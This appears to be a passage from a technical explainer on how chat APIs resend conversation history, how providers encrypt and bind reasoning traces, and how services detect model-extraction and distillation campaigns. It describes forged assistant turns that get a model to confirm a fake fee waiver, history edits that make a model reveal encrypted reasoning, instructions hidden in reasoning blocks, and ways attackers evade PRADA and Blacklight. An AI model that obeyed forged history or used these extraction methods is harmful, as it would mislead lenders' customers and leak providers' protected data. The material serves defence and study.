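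Because each request contains the whole conversation, any of the provider's servers can handle the next message, and developers can correct or shorten the history whenever they like. But resending the history uses a lot of tokens. If each of 20 exchanges adds 500 tokens, the conversation ends up 10,000 tokens long, while the 20 requests contain a total of roughly 100,000. Prefix caching greatly reduces the computation needed for most of these tokens.

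Anthropic's *Release notes* describe an alternative called message threads, in beta since November 2, 2026, in which the server keeps the conversation and the client sends only the new messages. A thread expires five minutes after its last request. An applicant may take longer than that to find a payslip, so the lender still needs its own copy of the conversation.

### When the client rewrites the record

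A client that sends the conversation history can change the record of what the model said. Suppose a lender's web page keeps the conversation in the applicant's browser. An applicant with a little technical skill can insert an assistant message that waives the arrangement fee, then ask the assistant to confirm the waiver. The model may well confirm it, because the history shows that it already agreed. An attacker can exploit the same weakness with an unfinished assistant turn, but a complete invented turn also passes any check that each message is well formed.

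The lender can prevent this by storing the conversation on its own server and accepting only the newest message from the browser. It then has to protect the stored conversations and eventually delete them. To avoid storing them, it can instead sign each assistant message, using a secret key to compute a code from the message and everything before it. The server rejects any conversation whose codes don't match.

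A model provider can't simply ban turns that its model didn't write, because developers have good reasons to include them. Some add examples of ideal answers, and others move a conversation from one company's model to another's. Anthropic's documentation page *Preserved thinking* explains how to include a turn from another provider's model. During 2026, however, Anthropic and OpenAI both began strictly checking the model's reasoning in the conversation history.

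### Why providers hide reasoning, and why rivals want it

A reasoning trace is the text a model writes while it works out an answer, and may include calculations, abandoned ideas and remarks about the instructions. An older page in Anthropic's documentation, *Extended thinking*, shows a reply with readable reasoning. Anthropic now encrypts the reasoning and returns it as a "thinking block". The client can't read this block but sends it back with the next message so that the model can build on it. With Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, developers see no reasoning text unless they ask for a summary.

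OpenAI also shows users only summaries, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), a Japanese news report on the company's defences.

One reason to hide the reasoning trace is that it can contain things the final answer leaves out, such as private data, hidden instructions or dangerous details. The other is to hinder distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers often distil their own models to make smaller versions, but the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that unauthorised distillation can copy a model's abilities without its safety measures.

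Anthropic and OpenAI have each measured how much more a model gains from training on another model's full reasoning than on a summary of it. 许 reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that a model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, while one trained on summarised reasoning scored 71.8%.

OpenAI trained two copies of one model on programming and defensive security work by an Astra-class model, then gave both a little reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. 日本時事新聞 lists their scores on two security tests. ExploitBench measures how far a model can exploit known software flaws:

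| Test | Stage and reasoning allowance | Trained on summaries | Trained on full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning, largest | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After reinforcement learning, largest | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| ExploitBench | After reinforcement learning, about 16,000 tokens | 18.0% | 13.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning, largest | 1.5% | 13.3% |
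| SEC-bench Pro | After reinforcement learning, largest | 30.6% | 38.4% |

Training a copy on full reasoning traces helped most when the copy could also reason at length, up to about 520,000 tokens. When the copy could use only a small number of tokens, training on summaries worked better. Hiding the full traces therefore makes the stolen material less useful, but a rival can still learn a good deal from summaries. Calculating how much of the skill the summaries conveyed would also require each model's score before this training.

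Rivals also collect outputs other than reasoning. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributes more than 150,000 exchanges to the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In some of them, Claude graded answers. Encrypting the reasoning does not hide these grades, which a developer can use as rewards in training.

### How outsiders got at encrypted reasoning

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI published *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. The people behind the campaign had extracted protected reasoning by manipulating their exchanges with the models, without breaking OpenAI's encryption, compromising a database or gaining direct access to stored conversations. Encryption protects the reasoning only on its way to and from the client, because the model has to be able to use its earlier reasoning. Once the model can read the text, the provider depends on it not to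 repeat it.

The activity began in early July. According to 日本時事新聞, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests on July 24 and 25, or about four each, few enough for most accounts to look ordinary. The request total counts attempts and doesn't show how much reasoning the campaign obtained.

*Stealing AI Reasoning Traces* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the abstract of a research paper about a weakness at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each provider's encrypted blocks were interchangeable between its conversations, users and models, so an attacker could move a block to a model with weaker safeguards and have that model reveal the contents.

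This also endangered people who had nothing to do with distillation. Developers often publish session logs without knowing what the encrypted blocks contain. The researchers decoded 315,320 blocks from public repositories and found 367 pieces of personal information and 182 credentials (such as passwords or access keys), about one credential per 1,700 blocks. A single working key can be enough to break into a system. An attacker could also hide instructions in an encrypted block and publish the log for someone else's AI agent to read.

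### Preserved thinking, step by step

Anthropic's rule against moving and re-using blocks is called preserved thinking. It works as follows:

1. The model reasons about a message and answers it. The interface returns the answer as text and the reasoning as an encrypted block.
2. The client stores both. With the next message, it sends them back along with the system prompt, the tools and all earlier messages.
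3. For each block, the interface checks whether everything before it is the same as when the model produced it. It also checks whether the current model can read the block and, for blocks from some models, whether the account may use it.
4. If the block passes, the model can use the reasoning, and Anthropic bills it as input. If it fails, the result depends on the reason.

| Why the block failed | What happens |
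|---|---|
| The system prompt, tools or an earlier message changed | The request fails with an error |
| The same, but the client has chosen to drop such blocks | The model answers without the block, and the reply lists it as dropped |
| The current model can't read blocks from the model that produced it | The interface drops the block without an error |
| An unlinked account produced it, on models with an account check | The interface drops the block without an error |

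Anthropic explains the first check in a help article, also called Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*. By editing the conversation before a block, a user could get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning. The company introduced the check in phases, starting with new accounts because distillation-related abuse was most concentrated there:

| Model | Conversation check, accounts created from August 31, 2026 | Conversation check, older accounts | Account check |
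|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 | Yes | No | No |

The rule applied first to new accounts, which spared established customers a sudden change but left older accounts able to edit the history on four of these models. The rule covers every account only on the two newest models, which Anthropic released on November 9, 2026. The account check links accounts in the same organisation, so two teams at one lender can usually share a conversation.

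None of this proves that the conversation is genuine, because a client can edit the history and delete the reasoning blocks that follow the edit, and the request then goes through. The applicant who invented a fee waiver could do the same if the lender's server accepted the history from the browser, so the lender still has to protect its own record.

An operator who wants to build a similar check can use authenticated encryption, a standard method that ties a secret text to a context:

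block = encrypt(key, reasoning, fingerprint of everything before it)

The fingerprint is a short code that changes if any character of the earlier conversation changes. When the block comes back, the server computes a new fingerprint from the request, and decryption fails if it differs from the original. The server can also store the model and account names in the block and check them against a list of permitted combinations.

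The hard part is deciding which changes count. A client's software might reorder fields or alter spacing, which makes no difference to the developer but changes a simple fingerprint. The operator should therefore convert each request to a standard form before fingerprinting it.

Even a simple check can reject honest clients. On January 23, 2026, months before preserved thinking, Anthropic's interface began rejecting reasoning blocks as having invalid signatures. According to Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026), each platform worked when used alone, and the temporary remedy was to avoid mixing traffic between Anthropic's own interface and those on Amazon's and Google's clouds.

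### A shortened conversation that now fails

Suppose a lender's assistant runs on Claude Fable 5.2 and has had 30 exchanges with an applicant about a mortgage. To save tokens, the lender's software replaces the first 20 exchanges with a one-paragraph summary and keeps the last 10 in full, including their reasoning blocks.

The model produced those blocks when the original 20 exchanges came before them. Now a summary comes before them instead, so all the blocks fail the check and the next request returns an error. The edit is honest, and before the rule it would have worked. The lender has three main options:

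| Option | What the model can use | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Stop shortening the conversation | Everything | Every request gets longer, up to the model's limit of a million tokens |
| Drop the failing blocks | The summary and the text of the last ten exchanges | The model may have to repeat its reasoning |
| Use Anthropic's own compaction feature | Anthropic's summary of the older exchanges and the exact text of the recent ones | It is still in beta, and the lender has to change its software |

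Dropping blocks takes the least work, but Anthropic recommends it only as a stopgap because it can greatly increase the number of output tokens. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so repeating 5,000 tokens of reasoning costs 20 cents, as much as sending 25,000 tokens of old conversation at the full input price. Keeping the history unchanged can therefore be cheaper than shortening it, especially since the server can reuse its cache when the beginning stays the same.

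Other common edits also have replacements. Developers who used to change the list of tools during a conversation can now add or remove tools with a separate instruction, also in beta. OpenRouter suggests that developers find the edits in their own software by setting the interface to drop blocks and logging which ones it drops.

If an applicant pastes in a passport number by mistake, the lender can delete it from the message, but the model may have repeated it in reasoning that the lender can't see. Anthropic tells developers to remove every reasoning block after the point where the sensitive text first appears.

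OpenAI adopted a similar rule for GPT-6.2. If someone rewrites an earlier message, its interface drops the reasoning that followed that message. Applications keep running, but a developer may notice only that answers have become slower, more expensive or worse. Anthropic's error is more disruptive but easier to diagnose. A developer could keep the error on during testing and drop the reasoning blocks instead in live use, where a failed request would leave an applicant without an answer.

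OpenAI also offers its own compaction feature, which keeps later reasoning usable. Such a feature needs protection too, because it processes the text the provider wants to hide. In October 2026, Mascellino reported in *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* that the security company Xint had extracted raw reasoning through a flaw in the feature.

### What the reported improvements measure

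OpenAI described its defences in *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on November 20, 2026. Besides tying reasoning to the conversation, it trains its models to refuse requests for their reasoning and uses separate classifiers to check inputs and outputs. The output check covers the data a model sends to tools, since reasoning can leak there even if the visible answer contains none.

To test these defences, OpenAI had six AI models attack its own. The attackers saw only what an outside user would see and could change their approach in response to the replies. 日本時事新聞 gives the average success rates:

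| Reasoning the attacker wanted | GPT-6 Astra, original defences | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated defences |
|---|---|---|
| From an earlier question | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current question | 22.9% | 0.9% |

The drop is large enough to be a convincing sign of progress, but both the model and its defences changed between the two columns, so the figures don't isolate the effect of any single measure. One of the six attackers could also have done much better than the average. The test measures how often AI attackers succeed, not how much reasoning real campaigns collect. If the 16,000 requests in July had each been an independent attempt, a success rate of 0.2% would still have produced 32 successes.

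Anthropic's estimate is closer to actual losses. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 12, 2026) cites early evidence that its new methods reduced how much data distillers harvested by around 90% to 99%. *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters report in the Deccan Chronicle, specifies that the company was counting reasoning tokens.

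The range is wide, since a 99% reduction leaves a tenth as much as a 90% reduction does. The company can count only the extraction it recognises on its own platform, so missing a campaign would make the defences look better. The count excludes final answers, which are also useful training data, and anything that distillers collect from other providers after moving there. Even a small remainder can be enough for a narrow skill, since Nie and colleagues copied most of one with only 2,000 worked answers.

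### Costs and objections

According to 许, Anthropic's defences include a classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning and has a false-alarm rate below 0.1%. At a rate of 0.1%, a provider with a million legitimate requests a day would wrongly block 1,000 of them. Since September 24, 2026, Anthropic has charged for requests it refuses for this reason, even when it has produced no output. This makes repeated attempts more expensive for attackers, but honest customers also pay when the classifier wrongly blocks their requests. OpenAI published no comparable false-alarm rate with its November results, so readers can't weigh its 0.2% figure against the harm to ordinary users.

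The defences also cost the provider money. Anthropic told customers and competitors that it had given up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of distillers' traffic. A provider that did nothing would keep that income, at least until a rival's copied model began to take its customers.

Critics also question the purpose of these measures. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* argues that distillation is standard practice in the industry and that doing it through closed models' interfaces has always been a grey area. The research institute Ai2, for example, trained its open Olmo models partly on the outputs of closed ones. Providers' terms may forbid this, but rules that make covert copying harder can also hinder open research.

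The most practical objection to withholding reasoning comes from people who run AI agents. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) argues that users pay for reasoning tokens and need them to trace what went wrong. An agent's reasoning isn't always reliable, but it often gives the first sign that the agent is about to do something harmful. Anthropic bills reasoning as output even when it doesn't return the text, so customers can pay for reasoning they can't read.

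The trace also gives the lender a kind of explanation. Suppose the assistant rejects a payslip because it misread a monthly income of 7,850 as 1,850. The full trace would probably contain the wrong number, and an auditor who saw it could correct the mistake at once. A summary might mention only that the income didn't match the application form, so the auditor would have to look at the payslip again or run the case several more times. Independent researchers who study how models reason have the same difficulty with summaries, on a larger scale.

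A provider could give full traces to approved auditors under contract, much as it can reserve precise scores for them, although each person with access could leak the traces. Customers can also log every tool call and require a person to confirm risky ones, since hiding the reasoning doesn't hide the agent's actions. If a lender needs the complete reasoning for every case, it can run an open model on its own servers, but it must then maintain them and may have to accept a less capable model.

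## Detecting extraction across queries and accounts

Some extraction attempts contain an unusual request, such as a demand that the model print its reasoning, but most consist of ordinary questions. Anthropic gives an example modelled on distillers' prompts, which asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete reasoning. Any consultant might write this, so it becomes suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Similarly, one applicant who asks for 5,000 and then for 5,001 is probably just curious, but a client who sends a thousand such pairs, covering every field on the form, is probably mapping the model.

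To notice this, a service has to remember earlier queries. Researchers call this approach stateful detection. The service can measure several things, and honest clients can look suspicious on each of them:

| What the service measures | What extraction can look like | An honest client who looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Far more queries than the client's business needs | A bank that rescores all its loans overnight |
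| Distances between queries | Many queries at the same distance from an earlier one | A car that photographs a road sign as it approaches |
| Near-duplicates | Long runs of inputs that differ in one detail | An applicant who tries several loan amounts |
| Coverage of the input space | Queries that reach rare cases as often as common ones | A tester who checks how the model handles unusual cases |
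| Payment and network traces | Many accounts with the same card, addresses or schedule | A company with a separate account for each office |

### PRADA: do the distances look natural?

Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, presented a detector for clients who copy neural networks. It doesn't judge whether any single query is malicious. For a service that recognises handwritten digits, it handles each new picture from a client as follows:

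1. The model classifies the picture, for example as a 7.
2. PRADA compares the picture with the stored pictures from the same client that the model also classified as 7, and records the distance to the nearest one.
3. It stores the new picture only if this distance exceeds a threshold, which keeps the store small. The threshold is the average of the nearest distances among the stored 7s, minus one standard deviation.
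4. Once it has recorded more than 100 distances, it discards extreme values and tests whether the rest follow a bell curve (a normal distribution).
5. If they deviate too far from the curve, it raises an alarm.

The test in step 4 is the Shapiro-Wilk test:

W = (Σ aᵢ·x₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

Here x₍ᵢ₎ are the distances in order of size, x̄ is their average, and the constants aᵢ are calculated from the values expected under a bell curve. W is close to 1 when the distances fit the curve. The operator chooses a limit δ, and PRADA raises an alarm when W falls below it.

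The method works because distances between random points in a bounded space nearly follow a bell curve, and Juuti and colleagues expected distances between honest queries to do the same. Many copying attacks start with real pictures and alter them in fixed steps to create synthetic ones. If an attack changes each of the 784 pixels in a picture of a digit by 0.1, the new picture lies exactly 2.8 from the old one (0.1 × √784), unless some pixels reach pure black or white. Hundreds of such pictures produce a spike in the distribution of distances.

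The table shows how many queries each attack had sent when PRADA raised the alarm:

| Attack | Digits, δ = 0.96 | Road signs, δ = 0.87 | Road signs, δ = 0.94 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and colleagues' line search | 5,560 | 5,020 | 5,020 |
| Papernot and colleagues' synthetic pictures | 120 | 430 | 430 |
| Large steps in random directions | 130 | missed | 440 |
| Colour changes | not tested | 550 | 440 |

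PRADA raised no false alarms with the two lower-risk settings, shown in the first two columns. With δ at 0.94, the false-alarm rate was 0.1%, but this excludes one kind of honest client that Juuti and colleagues simulated, a car that sends 30 pictures of each road sign as it gets closer. Pictures of the same sign are close together and pictures of different signs are far apart, so the distances don't fit a bell curve, and the stricter setting triggered many false alarms. The researchers concluded that PRADA may not be usable everywhere.

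The store also takes up memory. For a client who had sent 6,000 pictures of road signs, it used about 30 megabytes, so 100,000 such clients would need three terabytes.

An attacker who knows the detection method can add dummy queries that restore the bell curve. Juuti and colleagues estimated that this takes between 3 and 10 dummy queries for every useful one. The true number may be higher, because they calculated the distances the dummy queries would need but didn't produce images with those distances, and simple ways of producing them failed.

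Later attacks avoided PRADA without dummy queries. *ES Attack*, a 2020 paper, generated its pictures from random noise, and PRADA detected none of the 300,000 that the researchers checked. They also found PRADA too slow for a commercial service. According to *D-ADD* (2025), PRADA's main assumption holds for attacks that mix real and synthetic pictures, but PRADA misses general copying attacks such as KnockoffNets.

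### Blacklight: fingerprints of near-duplicates

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) addresses a different attack, in which the attacker searches for an altered picture that fools the model. Most queries in such a search are tiny variations of one picture. Blacklight looks for these variations across all accounts, so switching accounts doesn't help the attacker.

Comparing whole pictures would be too slow. Li and colleagues needed 23 minutes to compare one picture with a million others. Blacklight compares short fingerprints instead. A row of eight pixel values illustrates how it makes them:

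12, 14, 63, 60, 118, 121, 40, 7

Blacklight first rounds the values coarsely. Rounding down to multiples of 50 gives 0, 0, 50, 50, 100, 100, 0, 0. It then slides a window along the row. A window three values wide has six positions, starting with (0, 0, 50) and (0, 50, 50). Blacklight converts each window into a hash, a code that changes completely if any value in the window changes and is impractical to reverse. It also mixes in a secret value so that outsiders can't calculate the hashes.

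If an attacker changes 63 to 66, the rounded row stays the same and all six hashes match. Changing 118 to 155 alters only the three windows that contain that value, so the other three hashes still match. In a real 32 by 32 pixel image with three colour channels, one changed value affects at most 20 of 3,053 windows.

Blacklight sorts a picture's hashes by size and keeps 50 from one end as the fingerprint. Because hashes are effectively random, these 50 are like a random sample of the picture, but the same picture always gets the same sample. Blacklight flags a query if its fingerprint shares more than 25 hashes with any earlier one. Fingerprints for a million queries take up about two gigabytes.

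Li and colleagues tested Blacklight with five attacks on four image classifiers. Blacklight detected every attack, usually within seven queries, though detecting the slower Boundary attack took up to 48. With a false-alarm rate below 0.1%, it flagged at least 95% of the queries in every attack except Boundary. When the service rejected all flagged queries, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. If the service cleared its records daily and an attacker waited for each reset, the fastest attack would have taken about three years.

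Rejecting a query harms an honest user less than banning the account, because the next query still works. But some honest users send near-duplicate queries all day. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of security camera stills, which similarity-based detectors may flag.

Blacklight offers little protection against model copying in general, because it looks for near-duplicate queries and a copier can send 3,000 unrelated photographs. The halving searches that recover a decision tree do produce near-duplicates, but so do honest loan applicants who try different amounts. The operator of a loan service would have to look at how many variations a client sends and how many fields they change, instead of rejecting every near-duplicate.

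### How attackers learned from rejections

A client whose query is rejected learns that it was too similar to an earlier one. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023), Feng, Fawaz and colleagues used this information to defeat Blacklight and three other detectors.

Their method first sends noisy versions of a picture, adjusting the amount of noise according to which ones the service rejects, to find the smallest change the service usually accepts. The attack then continues its normal search with steps of about that size and draws a new query whenever the service rejects one. Larger steps make each answer less informative, but the attacker gets answers again.

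The table gives the results against Blacklight on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The query counts are averages for successful attacks and include those spent on learning about the detector:

| Attack | Output it needs | Success before adapting | Success after adapting | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Scores | 0% | 100% | 10,551 |
| Square | Scores | 0% | 84% | 173 |
| SurFree | Label | 0% | 93% | 1,006 |
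| HopSkipJump | Label | 0% | 50% | 27,620 |
| QEBA | Label | 0% | 50% | 37,924 |
| Boundary | Label | 0% | 38% | 4,262 |

Blacklight still hindered some of these attacks, but an attacker can choose the one that works best. For every detector and data set that Feng and colleagues tested, at least one attack succeeded 99% of the time or more. The extra queries would have cost between $1 and $18 on commercial services. Stricter Blacklight settings didn't solve the problem, because the attacks adjusted to them.

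One of the four detectors banned the account instead of rejecting the query, and kept a separate history for each account. The standard attacks succeeded against it without any change to the search, using fewer than 25 accounts, and the fastest needed two on average.

A service could hide that it has detected an attack by returning a misleading answer instead of rejecting the query. Li and colleagues considered this but decided against it, partly because the service would have to keep its false answers consistent and avoid accidentally giving true ones. The idea has since reappeared in advice about language models.

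### Too few queries or too many accounts

Detectors that analyze a client's query history need enough queries to work with. PRADA requires more than 100 distances between queries, but Tramèr and colleagues copied binary logistic models with 41 queries on average. An operator can't fix this by lowering the minimum, since 41 loan applications in a day is normal for a broker. For models this small, returning less detailed predictions or keeping the model private is more useful than detection.

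Copying a larger model takes more queries, but the attacker can spread them across many accounts. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) points out that this defeats detectors such as PRADA, because each account can look harmless. The service then has to work out which accounts are related.

Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, tested how much the text of queries can help detect extraction. In data from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, Khilar replaced 50 ordinary accounts with accounts controlled by a simulated distiller. The distiller's accounts together sent about 1,640 queries a week, or about 33 each. The monitor summarised each account's topics, compared them with those of earlier weeks, and searched for accounts whose topics had shifted in the same direction.

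When the distiller sent questions from a typical training set, the monitor detected the campaign in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. Monitors that examined one account at a time detected almost nothing. When the distiller mixed in ordinary users' questions, the best version still detected the campaign in 50% to 96% of weeks. Hiding also made the stolen data less useful in Khilar's experiments, where campaigns that escaped every detector gave a small model at most 42% of the improvement that an easily detected campaign did. A distiller might make up some of the difference by sending more queries.

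These results don't apply to a large provider. The distiller held 14% to 50% of the observed accounts, whereas a distiller with 50 accounts among 100,000 would hold 0.05%. Khilar found no detector that was both sensitive and reliable when the distiller's share was 2.5% or less.

The monitor also couldn't tell distillation from honest testing. When groups of 3 or 10 ordinary accounts ran a standard set of mathematics questions, as a company might do to compare models, they triggered alarms in about 80% of weeks. Better statistics can't remove this problem if the two groups send the same kinds of queries. Khilar proves that the detection rate can then be at most:

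false-alarm rate / share of weeks with such an honest group

If honest groups like this appear in one week out of ten and the provider accepts false alarms in one week out of a hundred, the provider can detect the campaign in at most one out of every ten weeks it runs.

### Accounts that take turns

The timing of requests provides evidence that doesn't depend on their content. A distiller needs software to decide which account sends each request, and this leaves a pattern that Khilar (2026) measured in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*.

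Suppose eight copies of a program share 40 accounts. Each copy sends a request, waits for the answer, and sends the next request from another account. About eight accounts are therefore busy at any time. Forty unrelated users would sometimes have four busy accounts and sometimes twelve. Khilar compares the two cases with a ratio:

R = variance of the number of busy accounts / sum of the individual accounts' variances

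If each account is busy a fifth of the time, its variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the variances of 40 accounts add up to 6.4. For unrelated users, the total also has a variance of about 6.4, so R is about 1. If exactly eight accounts are busy at any moment, the total never varies and R is 0. Real programs pause between requests, so their R falls between 0 and 1.

The timing method is most useful once the provider has identified part of a campaign. In Khilar's other study, when a content monitor raised a correct alarm, almost all the accounts it flagged belonged to the distiller, but it flagged only 12% to 31% of the distiller's accounts. Starting from a fifth of the accounts, the timing method ranked the rest within 20 minutes. For several kinds of account-switching software, it ranked a random campaign account above a random outside account 92% to 100% of the time. In records from a commercial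 service, it also found two groups, of 46 and 56 accounts, that appeared to relay requests.

A distiller can avoid detection by giving each copy of the program its own account and never switching accounts. If accounts have generous quotas, this does not reduce throughput. When quotas were tight and the number of simultaneous requests was limited, this tactic reduced throughput to between 55% and 61%. Quotas and timing analysis therefore work better together than separately.

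Khilar included a legitimate company that spread its work over ten accounts, and its traffic looked just like that of an extraction campaign. Timing can show that the same software controls several accounts, but not what the software is for.

### The campaigns of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The accounts produced over 16 million exchanges, or about 670 per account. Spread over a month, that would be about 22 a day, a rate many office workers exceed.

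| Developer | Exchanges | Share of the total | Signals that Anthropic describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | About 79% | Request metadata, infrastructure, timing that matched the public product plan |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | About 21% | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | About 1% | Shared payment methods, synchronised traffic, metadata that led to specific researchers |

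Anthropic also used network addresses, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Most of these signals are outside the text of the queries. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) likewise says that the industry relies mainly on metadata, addresses and infrastructure for detection.

Resellers supplied much of the access. One ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, another took its place. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. After Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

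Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning, a figure that Lawfare also cites. At 670 prompts per account, 100,000 prompts would take only about 150 accounts.

The largest campaign came later, between May and July 2026. Anthropic attributed its more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, according to ThePrint, an Indian news site. At its peak, the campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 a day per account. A simple volume limit might have caught these accounts.

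It would not have caught another method that Anthropic described in September. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that Moonshot forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as its own model's. Almost 300,000 requests went through 5,380 accounts in ten days, or between five and six per account per day. The questions came from real users, so their content wouldn't look artificial either. The customers didn't know that Moonshot was forwarding their requests. According to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, this exposed private material, including surveillance footage of someone being tracked.

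These attributions come from a competitor of the accused companies, and outsiders can't inspect the logs. DeepSeek had rejected a similar accusation in 2025, when *Nature* published the paper on the company's R1 model. DeepSeek's researchers said they had not trained R1 on reasoning examples copied from OpenAI's models, although the web pages used to train its base model may have contained AI-generated text.

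Critics also object that the accusers built their models from other people's work. Fortune (2026) raised the question of where standard industry practice begins. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. That lawsuit relied on copyright, whereas Anthropic accuses the distillers of breaking its terms of service and regional restrictions. The history weakens Anthropic's moral complaint but does not affect whether the accounts were fraudulent.

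### What the US agencies recommend

On September 8, 2026, US security agencies published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They say the Chinese government probably knew, and they consider distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

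The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025, so either the dates or the list must be wrong.

The agencies recommend three measures:

- Detect suspicious prompts, accounts and networks. Warning signs include new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and subscriptions with unusually high usage.
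- Subtly alter the responses to suspected distillers, so that the data they collect is worth less.
- Share intelligence between model providers, cloud platforms and the companies that resell access.

Sharing information helps because distillers automatically switch to another route when a provider blocks one. A reseller may also know that 500 customers share a payment card, while the model provider sees only the reseller's account. The White House had already promised in April to share information and support coordination between companies, but Lawfare found its planned actions underwhelming. Sharing also spreads mistakes, since an honest customer whom one provider flags may lose access to several.

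### An honest customer who gets altered answers

Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, including 24,000 that belong to distillers. Its detector catches 90% of the distillers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag 21,600 distillers and almost 10,000 honest customers, so nearly a third of its flags will be wrong.

One of them might be the lender, whose engineers sent the same 500 test questions from ten accounts before switching to a new model. If the provider blocks the accounts, the lender finds out and can appeal. If the provider subtly alters the answers instead, the engineers may conclude that the model is bad at reading contracts, and the lender won't know to appeal because nobody has told it about the alterations. It also pays full price for the altered answers. The assistant might give an applicant the wrong repayment terms if the alterations continue after the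 launch.

Distillers are better prepared than most customers to detect degraded or altered responses. According to CyberInsider, a security news site, the advisory describes quality checks that distillers run for this purpose. A distiller can also send the same question from a new account and compare the answers. A small business that relies on the assistant probably doesn't do either.

The evidence that altered responses prevent copying is also weak. *DistillGuard* (2026) tested nine defences that change a model's output and found that most gave limited protection even against the simplest attacker. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) examined a method that makes a model's text worse training material by changing how the model picks its words. Whether the method counted as effective depended on how many queries the attacker could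 send, what other data they had, and how they could use the interface. For classifiers, *D-ADD* notes that altering the scores without changing the label gives almost no protection, because the attacker can use the label alone.

A provider can restrict suspicious accounts without giving them wrong answers. It can withhold summaries of the reasoning, slow their queries, or ask for proof of identity. These measures inconvenience the lender too, but its engineers will notice them and can complain. If a provider does alter answers, it should at least leave unchanged those that people rely on for decisions about money, health or safety, and have a person promptly review each flagged account. Those answers are difficult to identify automatically, which is another reason to prefer visible restrictions.

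### What the countermeasures stop and what they cost

| Measure | What it stops or slows | How attackers get around it | Cost to honest customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limits | Fast copying from a few accounts | More accounts, or a longer campaign | Delays for large batches and sudden bursts of work |
| Identity checks | Cheap mass registration | Resellers, stolen identities, hired people | Less privacy, slower sign-up, exclusion of people without the right documents |
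| Altered responses | Training on unfiltered answers | Quality checks and comparison between accounts | Wrong or worse answers that they may not notice |
| Watermarks | Nothing directly, but they help to identify a copy | Rewriting the text before training | Possible small changes in the wording |

Rate limits alone do little against a campaign as large as the one Anthropic reported in February. With a limit of 100 exchanges a day each, 24,000 accounts could still complete 16 million exchanges in a week. A limit of 10 a day would stretch this to more than two months but make the service useless for most paying customers.

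Limits work better if the provider also closes fraudulent accounts quickly. Khilar's timing paper cites a provider's claim that its classifiers often ban distillation accounts in less than two hours. If an account can send 100 requests an hour and lasts two hours, a campaign of 16 million exchanges needs 80,000 accounts. Identity checks make each account more expensive. If they raised the price of a usable account from $1 to $20, the campaign would cost about $1.5 million more. These prices are invented, but an operator can substitute the prices that resellers charge.

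Anthropic has tightened its checks for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that distillers abused most. The burden falls on students and small companies, who often have the fewest documents to prove who they are. Checking every customer would be fairer in that respect but would mean collecting far more personal data.

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the model's text, such as a slight preference for certain words. A model trained on enough of this text may pick up the preference, which the provider can test for. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* notes that watermarks help with attribution and legal action but don't prevent copying, and most change the model's output somewhat. Reference-based detection needs no watermark and instead checks the suspected model's behaviour for signs of copying. Either method can give the provider evidence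 to use in court, but only after a rival has trained its model.

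## Testing a prediction service

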